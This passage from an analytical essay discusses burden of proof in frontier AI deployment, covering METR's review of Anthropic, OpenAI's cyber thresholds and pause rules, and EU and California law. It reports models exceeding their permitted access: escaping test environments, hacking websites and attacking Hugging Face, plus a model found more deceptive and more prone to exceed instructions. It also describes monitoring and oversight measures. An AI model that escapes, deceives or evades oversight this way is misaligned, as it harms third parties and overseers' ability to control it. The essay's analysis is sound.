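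METR's ratings of the argument depend partly on whether METR accepts the conclusion. An issue is "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. If the reviewers already know from other evidence that the conclusion is true, even a hopeless argument for it can't have an issue rated worse than "significant." METR says that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic hadn't provided enough of it. A reader judging Anthropic's own argument therefore needs METR's reasons as well as its ratings.

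METR's wording is also imprecise in one place. It writes that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would "likely disagree" that the risk is very low, and later that it would probably not have had enough evidence "to fully agree". The first phrase could mean that METR would have thought the risk was higher. The second means that it would have suspended judgement, which fits its objections better, since a flawed survey isn't evidence that a model can automate research.

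#### How good is the outside evidence?

The lack of reports about Opus 4.6 is negative evidence, and its strength depends on how likely a report would have been if the model could automate a key field. Suppose there was a 0.05 chance beforehand that it could, and a 0.8 chance of a credible report by May if so. The formula for Bruce's negative test then lowers the probability to about 0.01. If companies that automated their research would usually have kept it quiet, so that the chance of a report was only 0.2, the probability falls only to about 0.04. METR's own tests are important partly because they don't depend on what others choose to publish.

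Evidence from months of public use also can't have justified releasing the model. METR's agreement is about the risk as it looked in May, which leaves open whether Anthropic had good enough reasons for its conclusion in February. METR's criticism of the survey suggests that the published reasons were not good enough.

#### Anthropic's veto

Because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked METR's 2026 reviews before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. Anthropic could also veto a review. It removed nothing from the May review. In March, METR had rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

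A veto matters even if nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid one, and readers can't tell whether they have. One safeguard was that Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. Anthropic also showed that it was willing to let a damaging verdict through when it allowed the May review to be published. DeepMind's reviewers gave up access instead, so they worked mainly from public documents and had to guess at facts that METR could have asked about.

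METR has since used a different arrangement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives METR's own assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) says the companies could decide which of their unpublished evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR is a proponent in that report, so it has to support its own conclusions about risk.

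Other outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's later arguments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons and urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties. But outside review is not yet routine. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the company's report but had not done so.

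### What a decision-maker can do with these findings

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did far more than they needed to. They say that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for a description of the system and an analysis of how it might cause harm. That challenge would have been legitimate, and DeepMind would have had to answer it. By doing some of this work themselves, the reviewers gave DeepMind much more guidance about what to fix.

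METR could likewise have used only the questionnaire and the answers to show that the survey was inadequate. It needed evidence of its own because it also endorsed Anthropic's conclusion. Somebody who doubts METR's tests, or who thinks companies would hide automated research, can ask METR to defend that endorsement, but those doubts would not make the survey adequate.

Suppose an executive at Google has to decide whether to give Gemini 2.5 Pro access to important internal systems, and the only argument for doing so is DeepMind's safety case. After reading the review, she has good reason not to rely on that case. She can ask for tests of the whole system, a narrower claim, or evidence that the company's oversight works. She can't tell her colleagues that the reviewers found Gemini dangerous, and she would need other evidence to justify warning the public. If she also had a separate argument,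 such as one based on strict limits on what the model can do, the review wouldn't show that it fails.

Someone deciding in May 2026 whether to withdraw Opus 4.6 because it might automate dangerous research could reasonably have left it in use, since METR had independent grounds for thinking this risk was very low. But they could not have cited METR to justify using the same survey for the next model. METR states that its review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and a new model has not yet had months of safe public use when the company decides whether to release it.

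Anthropic could make a future survey more informative by following METR's suggestions, which include asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and letting staff give any percentage or at least choose an answer such as "<1% chance". If staff then gave very low figures, Anthropic would have better evidence than it had for Opus 4.6, but it would still need to show that staff can judge these probabilities and that partial automation isn't dangerous.

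## Who must show what before an AI system is deployed

METR could reject Anthropic's survey and still call the risk very low because it had its own evidence. Often nobody has such evidence. When a critic has found a flaw in the developer's argument but nobody has shown that the system is dangerous, the release decision depends on who has the burden of proof and on what happens by default if nobody meets it.

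### Does a critic have to describe the disaster?

A developer who hears that his safety argument is inadequate may fairly ask what the critic thinks will go wrong, but he should not require an answer before taking the objection seriously. The dispute over Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows why.

Anthropic listed eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as escaping the company's control or planting backdoors in code for later models to use. It argued that the risk from these was low and that its list was good enough for judging the overall risk. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but disagrees that it is good enough for that. He argues that Anthropic had thought about how to handle these eight dangers, so its success with them is little evidence of how it would handle one it hadn't expected.

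A critic can argue that a company's list of dangers is incomplete without naming a missing one. Suppose a company lists the dangers of its system, and four of the next ten incidents match nothing on the list. As a rough estimate, 40% of the danger lies outside it. If the chance of a catastrophe was 1% and the company's safeguards make the listed dangers a hundred times less likely, the chance falls only to about 0.41%, nearly all of it from unlisted dangers.

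Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a dangerous model. He says that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. Wilma's records of tubes that contained life but left the dish empty were the same kind of objection.

In cybersecurity, a complete description of how harm could happen may also teach people how to cause it. If critics had to publish such a description before their objections were considered, publishing it would sometimes do more damage than the system they were worried about.

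A critic has to show more when she asks for more. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz describes a request by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, for an emergency court order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards. To get such an order from an American court, a plaintiff generally has to persuade the judge that he is likely to win the case and that waiting would do serious harm. Uthmeier points out in his filing that OpenAI admits it doesn't fully know how its product works. That admission is a good reason to distrust assurances about the product, but it isn't evidence that the product will hurt anyone in Florida.

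### Why developers should have the burden

Akash Wasil and colleagues argued in *Affirmative Safety* (2024) that companies building high-risk AI should have to make a positive case that they are keeping the risks below acceptable levels. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence, which is also why taxpayers have to prove their income. Hardly any critics can get access to that evidence, though the outside assessors whom OpenAI engaged in November 2026 are an exception. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can get access to unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

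Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, write in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". They say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, outsiders will hear fewer specific objections, and a lack of objections will be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

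Developers also create the risk. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead while it tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks a company should be allowed to train a model only if it can guarantee that the model won't interfere with other people's systems, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the company's problem. Mowshowitz partly disagrees. He would accept some interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so, but not if the damage could be unlimited.

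The third reason is that the two possible mistakes cause unequal losses, as with the ladder, where losses of 99 and 1 gave a bar of 0.99. Suppose the company would bear only 9 of the 99, with the rest falling on strangers, but would bear the whole loss from a delay. Its own interests then give a bar of 0.9. So even a company that reasons perfectly may release a system too early if it sets the bar by its own losses.

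In practice the burden can end up on the critic. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes two OpenAI employees who told executives that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As far as the report shows, the employees hadn't predicted that particular attack, and they shouldn't have needed to.

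### Why critics should have it

The American policy writer Adam Thierer defends the opposite default, which he calls permissionless innovation. People should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. On this view, a critic does have to describe the harm.

One argument against making developers prove that nothing can go wrong is that they would have to prove a negative, so they would never release anything. No finite set of tests can show that a model will never do something. Mowshowitz made a related point in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, writing that no team, however skilled, can draw out a model's full capabilities the way the internet will after release.

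An objection such as "the tests may have missed something" also takes a minute to write and perhaps a month to answer. A competitor, or somebody who dislikes AI, could keep a model off the market by raising doubts faster than its developer can answer them.

Delay can hurt people too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid anything that might be dangerous, would also forbid the precautions. OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find security flaws before attackers do, so a late release may leave flaws open for longer. In the ladder example, suppose a delay causes a loss of 1 to the company and another 10 to its customers. Counting the customers' loss lowers the bar from 99/100 to 99/110, or 0.9. A company that counts only its own losses can therefore set the bar too high or too low, depending on whether it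 ignores more of the benefit or more of the harm.

Developers learn some things about a system only by letting people use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company takes this as support for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from each stage. But the episode also supports critics, because it shows that passing the earlier tests wasn't enough.

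### Standards in advance and credible objections

Asking a developer to prove a negative is less unreasonable than it sounds, because a safety case only has to show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). That claim allows for some risk, and the developer can make it easier to defend by narrowing the context, for example by giving the model no internet access.

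Negative claims are also easier to support if a problem would have left traces. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, will examine four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers. The first three are that training didn't encourage this, that strong tests don't bring it out, and that models haven't attempted it during internal use. The fourth is that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. The same premise made the argument about quintozene reasonable. If Apollo finds no attempts but also finds that OpenAI probably couldn't have detected them, the third claim has little support.

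Agreeing in advance on what will count as enough can protect developers from endless demands and critics from a developer who lowers the standard after seeing the results. Mowshowitz would let companies relax a rule when they have good evidence for doing so, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but he thinks they should need especially strong evidence when a model is about to fail the rule. He expects companies to rewrite or work around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

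A credibility test can deal with objections that take little effort to raise, but it shouldn't require an objection to be probably right. If releasing an unsafe system would mean a loss of 99 units and looking into an objection a loss of 0.5, the developer should look into any objection with more than about a 1 in 200 chance of revealing a danger that would otherwise be missed. "The tests may have missed something" adds nothing the developer hadn't already allowed for. "The tests ran without the tools that users will have" may well pass, although it describes no disaster.

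OpenAI applied a strict version of this idea to its own monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated systems check what models do and raise alerts. When an alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. They can pause it without anyone having to explain what the model was trying to do. The rule is practical because a pause in training can be short. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers.

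### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

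On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached this level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra had reached it.

The August statement is close to a cautious assertion that, for all OpenAI had shown, Astra might have Critical capabilities. It could have been correct even if later tests had put Astra well below the threshold, but the September statement would then have been false.

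Suppose OpenAI may rule out Critical capability only if its probability is below 0.05, and may report finding it only if the probability is above 0.9. (OpenAI gave no such figures.) Between those values it can do neither, so it needs a rule for how to treat the model in the meantime. OpenAI chose to be cautious, pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and extending its monitoring.

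How much a critic must show depends on whether safeguards are required when the company cannot rule out Critical capability or only when it finds that capability. If tests have put the probability of Critical capability at 0.03 and the critic shows that the model lacked important tools during testing, the probability might rise to 0.1. That is enough to trigger safeguards under the "cannot rule out" rule. Under the other rule, she would need to raise the probability above 0.9, which would probably mean running the model against real systems herself.

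A company could say that it cannot rule out a risk from almost any model, because nobody can rule out anything completely. It could also decline to say so when a delay would be expensive. The statement therefore needs a standard of evidence. In August, OpenAI cited strong results in its own evaluations and the judgement of experts, so it had more than a bare possibility.

By September OpenAI had direct evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During this test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

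#### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The release was consistent with the finding, which was about what the model could do, because the framework allows release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". But OpenAI now had to defend a claim about its safeguards, which a critic of the release could dispute while accepting everything OpenAI had said about Astra's abilities.

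A critic might start with the tests. When testers tried to trick Astra into forbidden cyber work, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore still got past the model itself, though other safeguards may stop these. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The strength of that result depends on the number of runs and on whether Astra could tell it was in a test. For example, no attempts in 100 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

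### Safety cases before training

A model can do damage while it is still in training, as the Hugging Face attack showed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", but the company doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

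According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, the proposal requires someone other than the team to write a dissent, and the team must respond to it. The dissenter looks for holes in the team's safety case and independently assesses the risk. The dissenter has to support that assessment, but any holes remain even if the support is weak. A team therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss the whole dissent by showing that its risk estimate is too high.

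The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 0.7 chance of vetoing an unsafe run and a 0.1 chance of vetoing a safe one. If they judge independently, an unsafe run gets past all three less than 3% of the time, but they block about 27% of safe runs. Reviewers who rely on the same document won't be fully independent, so the real gain in safety would be smaller. Mowshowitz would still give more people vetoes, including board members and technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

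A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Acknowledging an alert is much easier than showing that it is false, so this part of the proposal is easier to satisfy than the 30-minute rule.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI partly addressed deployment in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a model needs one safety review before employees can use it and another before it is released to the public. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that OpenAI held back. The evidence in that case went beyond a gap in the argument for deployment, since tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions.

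### Anthropic changes its default

Early company policies usually made stopping the default. An older edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it covered set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's protections were insufficient. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a commitment of this kind, under which sufficiently dangerous capabilities would require a higher standard of safety and security before the company continued training and deployment.

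Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that it dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under the old pledge, a critic who showed that Anthropic hadn't established that its safeguards were adequate gave it a reason to stop. Now Anthropic can agree with her and continue, arguing that a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. Like the resident who was right about the traffic lights causing one extra accident, she can be correct without changing the decision. To change it, she has to argue that pausing would be better than continuing.

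Anthropic's argument has some merit, because its pause might not make the world safer if others carried on. But the claim that competitors would carry on, and do worse, is Anthropic's own, so Anthropic has to support it. A critic may also point out that Anthropic's competitors can say the same about Anthropic. If each company waits for the others to stop, they may all continue even though each would prefer that everyone stopped.

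### Legal presumptions

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a presumption in Whately's sense. Article 51 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under this article, a model is presumed to have the relevant high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

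The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, it may add "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds these arguments insufficient, the model counts as having systemic risk, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

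Here the company is the critic, and it has to establish a rival conclusion about its own model to meet Article 52. A provider could argue convincingly that the amount of computing is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but that would only undercut the reasoning behind the threshold. The requirement is defensible because the provider knows its model best, and because losing means extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, rather than a ban. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but then it needs grounds of its own.

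California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They don't have to persuade an official before releasing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under that Act and one other law. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models the company uses internally.

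| Rule | Who must produce evidence | Standard | If nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | OpenAI | Rule out the capability, or show that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Stricter controls apply, and work that doesn't meet them pauses |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Staff who respond to the alert | Determine that it is a false alarm | The activity pauses |
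| OpenAI's proposal for training | The team that wants to train | Answer the dissent and avoid a veto | The run doesn't start or continue |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic, in its risk reports | Its own assessment of the risk | It may continue if it lacks a significant lead |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | The provider | Substantiated arguments about its specific model | Extra duties apply, but the provider may still sell the model |
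| California's law | Large developers | Publish an assessment | The developer may still release the model |

### Who decides whether the burden is met?

Under the companies' own rules, the developer both makes the case for deployment and judges it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed common standards that would require every company to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed limit. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) notes that the two do not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

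The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. So a company could appear to stay below a limit while its model became more dangerous, and a critic would have trouble showing it.

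Outside assessors help with this, within limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can conclude. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

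Even a well-designed rule depends on people who want it to work. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned, says that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that the remedy has to go deeper than particular rules or laws. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that people determined to get around a rule can usually find a way.

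Decision-makers also have to understand what they are deciding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its authors understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-written documents have made it weaker evidence. They want a decision-maker to state that her understanding is sufficient, support that claim by explaining the case and predicting what would change it, and list what she doesn't understand. They treat her unease as a possible sign of a defeater that nobody has yet put into words. So far they have tried the method on only two scenarios, and nobody has taken the tests they devised.

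Barrett and colleagues hold that a decision not to deploy also requires sufficient understanding. That seems too demanding if it means someone must understand a system well before refusing to release it. A handyman can stay on the ground without knowing how a ladder might break, but he does need to know what work will go undone. Likewise, anyone who holds back a model that hospitals or security teams are waiting for needs to know what they will lose by the delay.
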